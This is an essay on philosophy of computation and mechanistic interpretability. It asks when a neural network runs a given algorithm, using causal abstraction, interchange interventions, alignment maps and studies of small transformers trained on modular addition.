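A harder version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has added many times, but never with numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus. If both numbers are below 57, x quus y equals x + y; otherwise it equals 5. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she was adding and that 5 would have been the wrong answer.

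Entering 68 + 57 into a machine and checking the answer is not enough to establish that the machine is adding. Every machine has a largest number it can handle, and endlessly many functions agree with addition up to that point and differ from it afterwards. Machines also malfunction. Schweizer describes a device that its makers intended to add. It passes 50,000 tests, but because of a hidden fault it gives wrong answers for some larger numbers. He thinks there is no fact about whether it is adding with occasional errors or correctly computing some other function. The faulty device obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a sound one, and its answers are errors only by a standard that people bring to it. Piccinini would say that the device's purpose sets the standard, but Schweizer replies that the purpose exists only in the minds of its designers.

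Looking inside the device helps more than Schweizer allows. Suppose it is an adding machine with a stuck wheel in the thousands column. Someone who describes it as using the column method with one stuck wheel can predict which sums will be wrong, by how much, and what will happen when the wheel is freed. If they instead say that it perfectly computes an unusual function, they have to list the exceptions to addition, and have no reason to expect that freeing the wheel will remove them all. Schweizer could answer that the first description is merely more useful. Kripke's sceptic could also raise the same doubt about the parts, and ask why a lever's job is to carry rather than to do something that has looked like carrying so far.

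These replies may show that the words "carry" and "error" depend on people, but not that everything in the description does. If a mechanic removes the lever between the units and the tens, the sums that need it will come out wrong, whatever anybody calls the lever. The machine's construction determines which answers depend on which parts, though interpretation may determine whether the machine is adding. A claim about an algorithm is largely a claim about that kind of dependence, so much of it would still hold even if Schweizer were right about the rest.

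### How the accounts apply to column addition

The accounts agree most on the cases that people find obvious. The table below shows whether each system performs column addition under each account, not just whether it gives correct sums. The calculator has circuits that work out a digit and a carry for each column, and the emulator is a laptop program that reproduces those steps one by one. The lookup table is a device that finds each sum in a stored list. Defenders of these accounts mostly discuss other examples, so the table gives the verdicts that the accounts' conditions seem to imply.

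| Account | Calculator | Lookup table | Wall | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Yes, under some mapping | Yes, under some mapping | Yes |
| Causal (Chalmers) | Yes | No, because nothing in it acts as a carry | No, provided that "separate parts" has a clear meaning | Yes |
| Mechanistic | Yes | No, though it computes sums in another way | No, because computing isn't its purpose | Yes, by means of a different mechanism |
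| Semantic | Yes, if its states stand for digits | No, though it may compute sums | No, because nothing in it stands for a number | Yes, if its states stand for digits |
| Robust mapping | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Observer-relative | Yes, under a useful interpretation | Only under a contrived interpretation | Only under a useless interpretation | Yes, under a useful interpretation |

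## How the question is tested inside a neural network

A mechanic can test how the brass adding machine works by altering its carrying lever and seeing which sums change. Researchers can do the same with a neural network, and more easily than with a brain, because they can read and overwrite any activation and rerun the network on the same input as often as they like. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this access in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to develop Chalmers's causal account of computation. In their version, experiments can test whether a network runs a given algorithm.

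### Causal models and interchange interventions

Researchers describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. In a model of column addition, the variables might be the digits and carries. In a model of a network, they are the activations, and the weights set the rules.

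A researcher intervenes on a causal model by overriding one variable's rule, holding that variable at a chosen value, and letting everything after it run as usual. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the system on a base input and a source input, then replaces the variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run and lets the base run finish.

A researcher runs the algorithm on one input but replaces the value of one variable with the value it takes on a second input. The result predicts what the network will output when she swaps the matching activations in the same way. If the prediction is right for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simplified description that still correctly represents the causes of its behavior.

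### A network that compares two pairs

Their main example comes from a test that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "false" otherwise. Two diamonds and two smiling faces should get "true", and so should a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. A diamond with a square and two identical circles should get "false". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

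Let each object be 0 or 1. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they differ, and B2 is defined the same way for the last two. The answer C is 1 ("true") if B1 and B2 are equal. An engineer could build this from three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs match.

Geiger and his co-authors also give a small network for the task, with weights chosen by hand. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, and its first layer computes

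h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If x1 and x2 match, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. So h1 + h2 equals |x1 − x2|, which we can call a, and h3 + h4 equals |x3 − x4|, which we can call b. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

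An output of zero counts as "true" and anything larger as "false".

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Value before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | true |

The network gives the correct output for all 16 possible inputs, but this doesn't show that B1 and B2 occur inside it. The proposal is that h1 and h2 together stand for B1, which is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, and that h3 and h4 stand for B2 in the same way. The second layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

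For example, let the base input be 1, 1, 1, 0 and the source input be 0, 1, 0, 0. In the base input, the first pair matches, so B1 is 1, and the second pair differs, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 are not equal, so the algorithm's answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair differs, so B1 is 0. Putting the source's B1 into the algorithm's base run makes B1 and B2 equal, which changes the answer to "true".

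The network's first layer is 0, 0, 1, 0 on the base input and 0, 1, 0, 0 on the source. Overwriting h1 and h2 with their source values gives 0, 1, 1, 0. This makes a and b both 1, so the value before the last ReLU is −1.98 and the output is 0, which means "true". The answer has changed as the algorithm predicts, although "true" is wrong for the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The network's ordinary answers alone would have given no reason to expect this. Because the output depends only on a and b, the prediction also holds for the other 255 combinations of base and source, and for B2 as well as B1.

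The test can also reject an algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network. Suppose the proposed algorithm compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then checks whether the two results are equal. When every object is 0 or 1, it returns "true" for the same inputs as the network does, those with an even number of 1s. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both produce zeros throughout the network, although x1 and x3 match in the first and differ in the second. No part of the network after the first layer has the information needed to compare x1 with x3, so none can represent that comparison. The network therefore does not run this algorithm, even though it is weakly equivalent to the one the network does run.

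### Alignment maps

Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that networks can learn the task from examples, but that researchers examining one found no set of units that corresponded to B1. Each unit carried a little information about several things. The researchers did find the two comparisons after rotating the activations, which means describing them along different axes.

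For example, suppose a layer has two activations, p and q. Instead of p and q, a researcher can use

u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (q − p)/√2.

This loses no information, because she can always work out p and q from u and v. A one-to-one translation like this is called an alignment map. To use one in an interchange intervention, she translates the activations from both runs, swaps u but not v, translates the result back into p and q, and lets the network continue.

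Researchers usually search for the map automatically with a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay frozen. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) use a version that can only pick out a few dimensions of the activations. The researchers then test the finished map on new pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses this measure.

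Geiger and colleagues make translation part of their definition of running an algorithm. A network runs an algorithm if, after some permitted translation, its variables fall into groups that correspond to the algorithm's variables and respond to interventions in the same way. In symbols, the requirement is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network under an intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's definition of simulation has a similar form but covers only the network's normal operation, while this equation must also hold under interventions. Whether it holds depends largely on which translations are permitted.

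### A circuit with a missing step

Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a second circuit for the same task. It has two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else depends on it. The circuit computes D2, the final answer, from all four inputs in a single step, and C copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair matches.

A one-to-one change of variables turns the direct circuit into the algorithm with two comparisons. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct because the last two objects differ. This works for every input because D1, the result of the first comparison, and D2, the final answer, together determine the result of the second comparison.

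However, interventions on the new variables are odd, because they can mean rebuilding the part of the circuit that produces the answer. Suppose someone wants to set B1 to 0 and leave B2 alone. Fixing D1 at 0 is not enough, because C doesn't depend on D1. She also has to give D2 a new rule, so that it is 1 exactly when the last two objects differ.

To turn B1 and B2 back into D2, the translation has to check whether they are equal, which is the algorithm's last step and one that the circuit doesn't perform. The definition of simulation had a similar loophole, since a decoder could carry out the step that the network was supposed to perform. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition requires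 each of the algorithm's variables to have its own block of the network, and B2 has no block in the direct circuit.

Geiger and colleagues accept that people may feel strongly that the direct circuit doesn't run the algorithm with two comparisons. They still count it as running the algorithm if this translation is permitted, because the translation gives an experimenter complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They think we can expect little more from a causal account. Most people who ask whether a model really adds in columns would probably want more, because they want to know whether the carrying happens in the model or in somebody's description of it.

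### The non-linear representation dilemma

If researchers permit every one-to-one translation, the problem spreads far beyond one circuit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
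- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations always determine which input the network received, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from them. The third assumption ensures that, after a swap, the map can translate the variables' new values back into some activations that give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

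The hand-built network breaks the second assumption, which is why we could rule out the comparison of x1 with x3. Sutter and colleagues show, however, that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the assumption if its numbers have unlimited precision.

They also trained maps to see whether such matches occur in practice. For the task with two pairs, each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers. With rotations, the intermediate comparisons were harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network makes them. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks. The most complex maps reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

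In the other task, two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and Kristi then gives it to someone. The model has to continue the sentence with "Juana". Sutter and his co-authors tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They looked for it in the Pythia language models, a family of transformers of different sizes. The two smallest models never learn the task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. Such maps reached 100% on models with random weights.

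The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. The trained map's success on them is therefore more disturbing than the theorem. Random weights contain no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied most of the solution.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the task at about step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training leaves the algorithm's variable in a form that the model's later layers can easily use. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation tempting but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the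 model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute part of the answer.

The non-linear representation dilemma concerns which maps a researcher should allow when matching an algorithm's variables to a network's internal states. If she allows only linear maps, such as rotations, she may miss an algorithm whose variables the network stores in some other way, but if she allows every map, she will find any algorithm she looks for. Researchers have no accepted principle for choosing a limit between these extremes.

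Geiger and his co-authors regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments. Putnam's labels for the rock described a single sequence of events. The maps in the theorem also give the right results under interventions, so they meet the kind of condition Chalmers added to rule out rocks. The variables are also separate once the map has translated them, which supports Sprevak's complaint that nobody had said clearly enough what separate parts are.

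The comparison with the rock is imperfect. The theorem's map requires complete information about the network's activations and how they affect its output, whereas anyone can relabel a rock after the fact. The trained maps also worked on test sentences not used in their training, while labels for the rock's past don't predict its future. However, the trained maps failed when the test sentences contained only new names. A map that captured a general method for picking out the other person should not have depended on which names were in its training data.

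### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their broad definition of running an algorithm. They argue that a true claim that a system runs an algorithm may explain very little. They think any successful translation would be enough for someone who wanted to understand only one artifact, at one time, on a fixed set of inputs. But researchers see only a sample of what a model does and want to predict the rest, as well as what it will learn next. The tasks that interest them, such as summarising text, also have no complete list of cases.

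Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike, and we think that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too. If she fails, we should conclude that she never had the general method. We can't make such a prediction from a translation like the one for the direct circuit, because it doesn't specify how arrows would enter the comparison.

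Geiger and his co-authors cite a 2025 study by Huang and others as evidence that simple maps can support predictions. Huang's team used only linear maps to find variables that helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

The hand-built network shows why it matters how a network stores a variable. Suppose the objects can be any whole numbers, and the input is 200, 0, 1, 0. The objects in each pair differ, so the answer should be "true". But a is 200 and b is 1, so the value before the last ReLU is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network answers "false". It makes this mistake whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero. Someone could predict this from knowing that the network stores each comparison as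 the size of a difference, but not from knowing only that it compares two pairs.

Strictly speaking, the network then runs an algorithm with these exceptions built in. Geiger and colleagues discuss similar cases and suggest that the simpler algorithm, though slightly wrong, may still explain more if it predicts better or if the wider system treats the exceptions as errors. This resembles the reply to Kripke's sceptic about the adding machine with a stuck wheel.

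This seems the right way to judge most claims about language models. People who ask whether a model adds in columns usually want to know, among other things, whether it will get longer sums right. But good predictions can't replace interventions, since a model that added by counting would get longer sums right too.

### A carry that the model does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps, instead of complicated ones, isn't safe either. One of its examples is the carry in two-digit addition.

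Suppose a network that adds numbers has two activations, p and q. The first, p, is 1 when a sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, q, stays at 0 on ordinary sums, although raising it to 1 would increase the answer by ten and lowering it to −1 would reduce it by ten. The network doesn't use p to set q, so neither is a carry that it uses.

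The rotation from before gives u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (q − p)/√2. The base sum is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. In the base run, p is 1 and q is 0, so u is 1/√2 and v is −1/√2. In the source run, u is −1/√2. Swapping in the source's u and translating back gives p = 0 and q = −1, so the network answers 81, as the column method predicts for 27 + 64 without the carry. The swap has connected p to q, although the network never does. Sutter and Yao's team call a variable like u a parasite feature.

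Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but searches that used only rotations of its activations had failed to find a variable that acts as the carry. Researchers found one by allowing a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the activations and then stretch or skew just two of the resulting dimensions. The variable controlled the tens digit much as a carry should.

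Two further checks suggested that the model doesn't use this variable as its carry. The first moved sums to different points in the two dimensions and recorded how the answers changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed by ten when sums moved at right angles to this direction, not along it. The unaltered sums all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. If the model had been using the variable as its carry, the two kinds of sum should have lain on opposite sides of the boundary where the answer changes. In another model, Pythia 1B, a genuine feature passed this check. The feature was the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and singular and plural subjects lay on the expected sides of the boundary.

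The second check was to remove the two dimensions from Llama's activations. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the two dimensions for adding, but not proof, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry, since the model could store one in a form that linear maps can't find.

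In other tests, the direction that detected carries could be used to change the model's answers by amounts other than ten, as if the model ran a method in which carrying added the wrong number. In Pythia 1B, the team found a variable for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, as in "the woman next to the counter are".

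Makelov and others had described a similar illusion in 2024. One of their two directions had no effect on the output, and they argued that a variable relying on it couldn't be faithful to the network. Wu and others replied that a genuine variable might also lie partly in such a direction. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless interventions of this sort from harmful ones, which push the network into states it doesn't reach on its own. *Parasite Features* stresses that the two directions are causally unrelated in the network's normal operation, but admits that "causally unrelated" is hard to define in general. The claim that they are unrelated is easy to accept for a subject's gender and a verb's number. It is harder to accept for addition, because carrying and changing an answer by ten belong together in the column method.

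### More than one algorithm

Even a well-behaved map may not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network. Sometimes this is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The hand-built network also fits an algorithm that compares the first pair and then does everything else in one step. This algorithm describes the same calculation in less detail, much as taking a remainder can replace several subtractions in Euclid's method.

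Other cases involve a real conflict. The translation between the direct circuit and the algorithm with two comparisons works in both directions. If researchers permit this translation, they cannot use interchange interventions to show that a system compares the second pair instead of computing the final answer directly.

Researchers disagree about whether a network has one right description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want something like strong equivalence, in which an explanation's intermediate states match the network's activations layer by layer, and they argue that the ideal explanation of this kind is unique. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They note that biologists study cells,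 organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and think the best way to divide up a network may similarly depend on whether the goal is to control it, predict it or detect deception.

Both views can be partly right about algorithms. Researchers can choose the level of detail, but whatever they hope to explain, the hand-built network doesn't compare x1 with x3 at any level after its inputs.

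### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can test how far to trust these methods by trying them on networks whose algorithm is known. For this purpose, Lindner and colleagues, in *Tracr* (2023), wrote a compiler that turns programs in RASP into the weights of a working transformer. RASP is a small language that Weiss and others designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, researchers can then check an interpretability tool's output about the transformer against the original program.

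Researchers can also use compiled transformers to test alignment maps. The compiler assigns each variable to particular activations, so researchers already know which activations represent which variables. If a method also found a very different algorithm in the same transformer, with high interchange accuracy, that would be a reason to restrict the method to fewer maps.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from the transformer weights they had been compiled into. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. So a good many of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original but not identical to it. Some may differ only trivially, while others may use a different algorithm, and the percentages alone don't distinguish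 them.

Lindner and colleagues say that nobody is likely to compile a complete language model this way, and that compiled transformers are less efficient and less realistic than trained ones. A method could therefore pass every test on compiled transformers and still fail on a network that learned its own procedure.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses trained networks, but what some of them compute is still known in advance. The networks are given images of handwritten digits and must classify whether certain digits are at least 5. In some of the training data, the ink always agrees with the digit's value, so a network could succeed by using the ink instead. In 20 of the 50 networks, the researchers trained each internal classification to follow a rule they had picked at random, so they knew what it depended on. Accuracy on new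 images of the same kind couldn't show whether a network was using the digit or the ink. To find out, the researchers had to overwrite the classifications inside the network and see how its answers changed.

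## Small transformers trained on modular addition

Unlike a compiled transformer, a network trained on examples comes with no record of the algorithm it runs. Small transformers trained on modular addition are the most closely studied networks of this kind. The task has so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all.

### The task

In modular addition, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. A person would probably add the numbers and then subtract p if the sum was p or more. Someone who saw only a network's correct answers might assume that it did the same.

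Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with p = 113. The numbers are given as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The training examples covered 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got those right but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a kind of late improvement that researchers call grokking. A table of the training examples would not contain the answers for the other pairs, so the network must have learned a more general procedure.

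### Adding angles

Nanda's team concluded that the network treats each number as an angle and adds by turning around a circle. Let k be a whole number, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The procedure has four steps:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
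3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which a similar identity builds from the results of step 2.
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 4 and b = 5. The number 4 lies at 206° on the circle, where the cosine and sine are −0.90 and −0.43. The number 5 lies at 257°, where they are −0.22 and −0.97. The identities in step 2 give −0.22 and 0.97, which is the point at 103°, where the number 2 lies. The scores are then cos(2π(9 − c)/7):

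| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score goes to 2, the correct answer. But no step produces a 9 and then subtracts 7 from it. Since 9 and 2 have the same place on the circle, the wrapping needs no step of its own. An observer who assumed that the network added in the ordinary way and then subtracted p would be right about every answer and wrong about the procedure. (Some networks do work more like the observer's guess. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about hours, days and months by first finding a base-10 sum and then converting it to the right cycle.)

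The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but with p = 113 the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency, so using only one would be risky. The network uses five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A Fourier transform can rewrite any pattern as a sum of waves, so describing a network in waves is informative only if the description needs few of them. For p = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies, but the weights that turn each number into activations had sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network used only five of these. The attention, the feed-forward activations and the final scores also rose and fell regularly as a and b changed. Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since a network could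 store numbers as waves and then do something unexpected with them.

They next checked whether the activations contained the terms that step 2 requires. The weights from the feed-forward layer to the scores closely matched ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% as large as the weights themselves. Each wave is multiplied by a particular combination of activations. At k = 14, the combination for the cosine should be a multiple of cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The fitted coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values that the identity requires. For all ten combinations, one term of the predicted form accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. A weighted sum of the five predicted scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

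The network might not use a pattern even if it fits this well, as with the direction that detected carries in Llama. So Nanda's team also altered the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. When the team removed the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that the final weights read, the network did worse than random guessing. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 feed-forward units, each of which mostly followed a single frequency, with values from fitted formulas. This raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

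These ablations are cruder than interchange interventions, since deleting a frequency shows that the network needs it but not that it plays the exact role it has in the algorithm. But they use the Fourier transform instead of a complicated, trained alignment map. The transform is linear and depends only on p, so it can't contain a hidden solution to the task. Together, the results are strong evidence that the network runs a definite procedure based on a few frequencies.

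The procedure also changed during training while some of the answers stayed the same. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss on the training examples with the five frequencies deleted. This loss fell for the first 1,400 passes, which suggests that the network was memorising the examples without using those frequencies. It then rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, although the ordinary loss on the training examples stayed flat. The network was apparently starting to compute answers that it had previously looked up, and testing it only on the training examples would not have revealed the change.

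The identities require multiplication, which the ReLU units in the feed-forward layer can't do directly. Nanda's team found the products in the activations but didn't show how the layer produced them.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda's procedure the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59. Some had ordinary attention, in which the weight given to one number can depend on the other, so the network can in effect multiply them. Others had fixed attention, which always weights both numbers equally. These networks can add the embeddings of a and b (the lists of activations that represent them) but can't multiply them at that stage.

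Zhong's team found that the networks with fixed attention also place the numbers on circles, but then average the two points. Two standard identities show where the average lies:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The second factors, cos(w(a + b)/2) and sin(w(a + b)/2), give a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor that both lines share depends only on the difference between a and b. Its size sets how far the average lies from the centre, and if it is negative, the average points the opposite way.

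To get the answer, the network has to double the angle. This also removes the problem with opposite directions, since angles that differ by 180° become the same when doubled. The feed-forward layer can double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can together compute an absolute value. But the result still grows and shrinks with the average's distance from the centre. The score is therefore

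|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza, because the averages lie inside the circle and each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

With p = 7 and k = 1, several pairs of numbers give the answer 2. The table shows the score that each procedure gives to that answer:

| Inputs | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
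|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

Both procedures rank 2 first every time. But 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre and the Pizza procedure has little margin for error. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

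### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used these properties to tell trained networks apart. One measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses should be the same if the network uses only the average of the embeddings, but they generally differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing one then depends on the other. Another measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0, when the correct answer's score depends entirely on a − b, to 1, when it doesn't depend on a − b. They also tested the network after removing all but one or a few of the circles from the embeddings.

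| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy with one circle | Doesn't vary with a − b | Falls to zero for some values of a − b |

When only one circle was left in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

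The type of attention alone doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. Zhong's team trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention increased, the learned procedure changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher level of attention. Some networks near the boundary may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. After several tries, the team found a wide network with fully ordinary attention that met their definition of the Pizza. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those networks' procedures for later work.

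The two kinds of network are weakly equivalent if only the chosen answer counts as output, since both can get every sum right, but not if the scores count too. An observer who could see the scores might therefore detect a difference without examining the network's internals, as a psychologist does with response times. Inferences from either kind of evidence can be wrong. For example, a network can average the two numbers and still produce scores that look like the Clock's.

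### How the network doubles an angle

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports such scores in the feed-forward layers of networks with fixed attention. The paper aims to explain the doubling itself, which Zhong's team had mostly checked by running the layer on every input.

Let s = w(a + b)/2 be the direction of the average. In Yip's account, each feed-forward unit has a preferred direction φ and responds with a strength proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), so it is active only when the average points within 90° of φ. When active, it adds a wave, cos(wc − 2φ), to the scores of the possible answers, and the peak of this wave is at twice the preferred angle. Units that prefer directions close to s respond most strongly, and their waves peak close to 2s. With a very large number of evenly spread units, the total would be the integral

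∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn. A real network has a limited number of units, so its total is an approximation, like the area under a curve estimated with rectangles. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%. They trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of them, every unit's input and output frequencies matched, as the account requires. In those 100, the error was below 10% for most frequencies, so the account fits many of these networks but not all.

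The layer adds up weighted activations, as every feed-forward layer does, and the integral explains why the total comes out right. Someone could say that numerical integration is part of the algorithm, or that it belongs to the mathematics people use to understand the algorithm. The network does the same additions either way, so the question of whether the layer performs numerical integration seems to be about what to call them.

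The networks averaged their inputs, so they should have been Pizzas, but the Clock formula fitted their scores better, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker waves in the feed-forward units, usually at twice the main frequency. These waves add a second term to the score, proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). In the example with p = 7, −cos(w(a − b)) is 0.90 for 3 and 6, where the Pizza's score is weak, and −1 for 1 and 1, where it is strong. The second term therefore evens out the scores and hides their dependence on a − b. This needn't conflict with Zhong's finding that the Pizza formula fits best, because Zhong's team fitted the formulas after removing the other circles.

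### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which it compares with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add mod 91 by adding mod 7 and mod 13, then finding the answer that fits both results.

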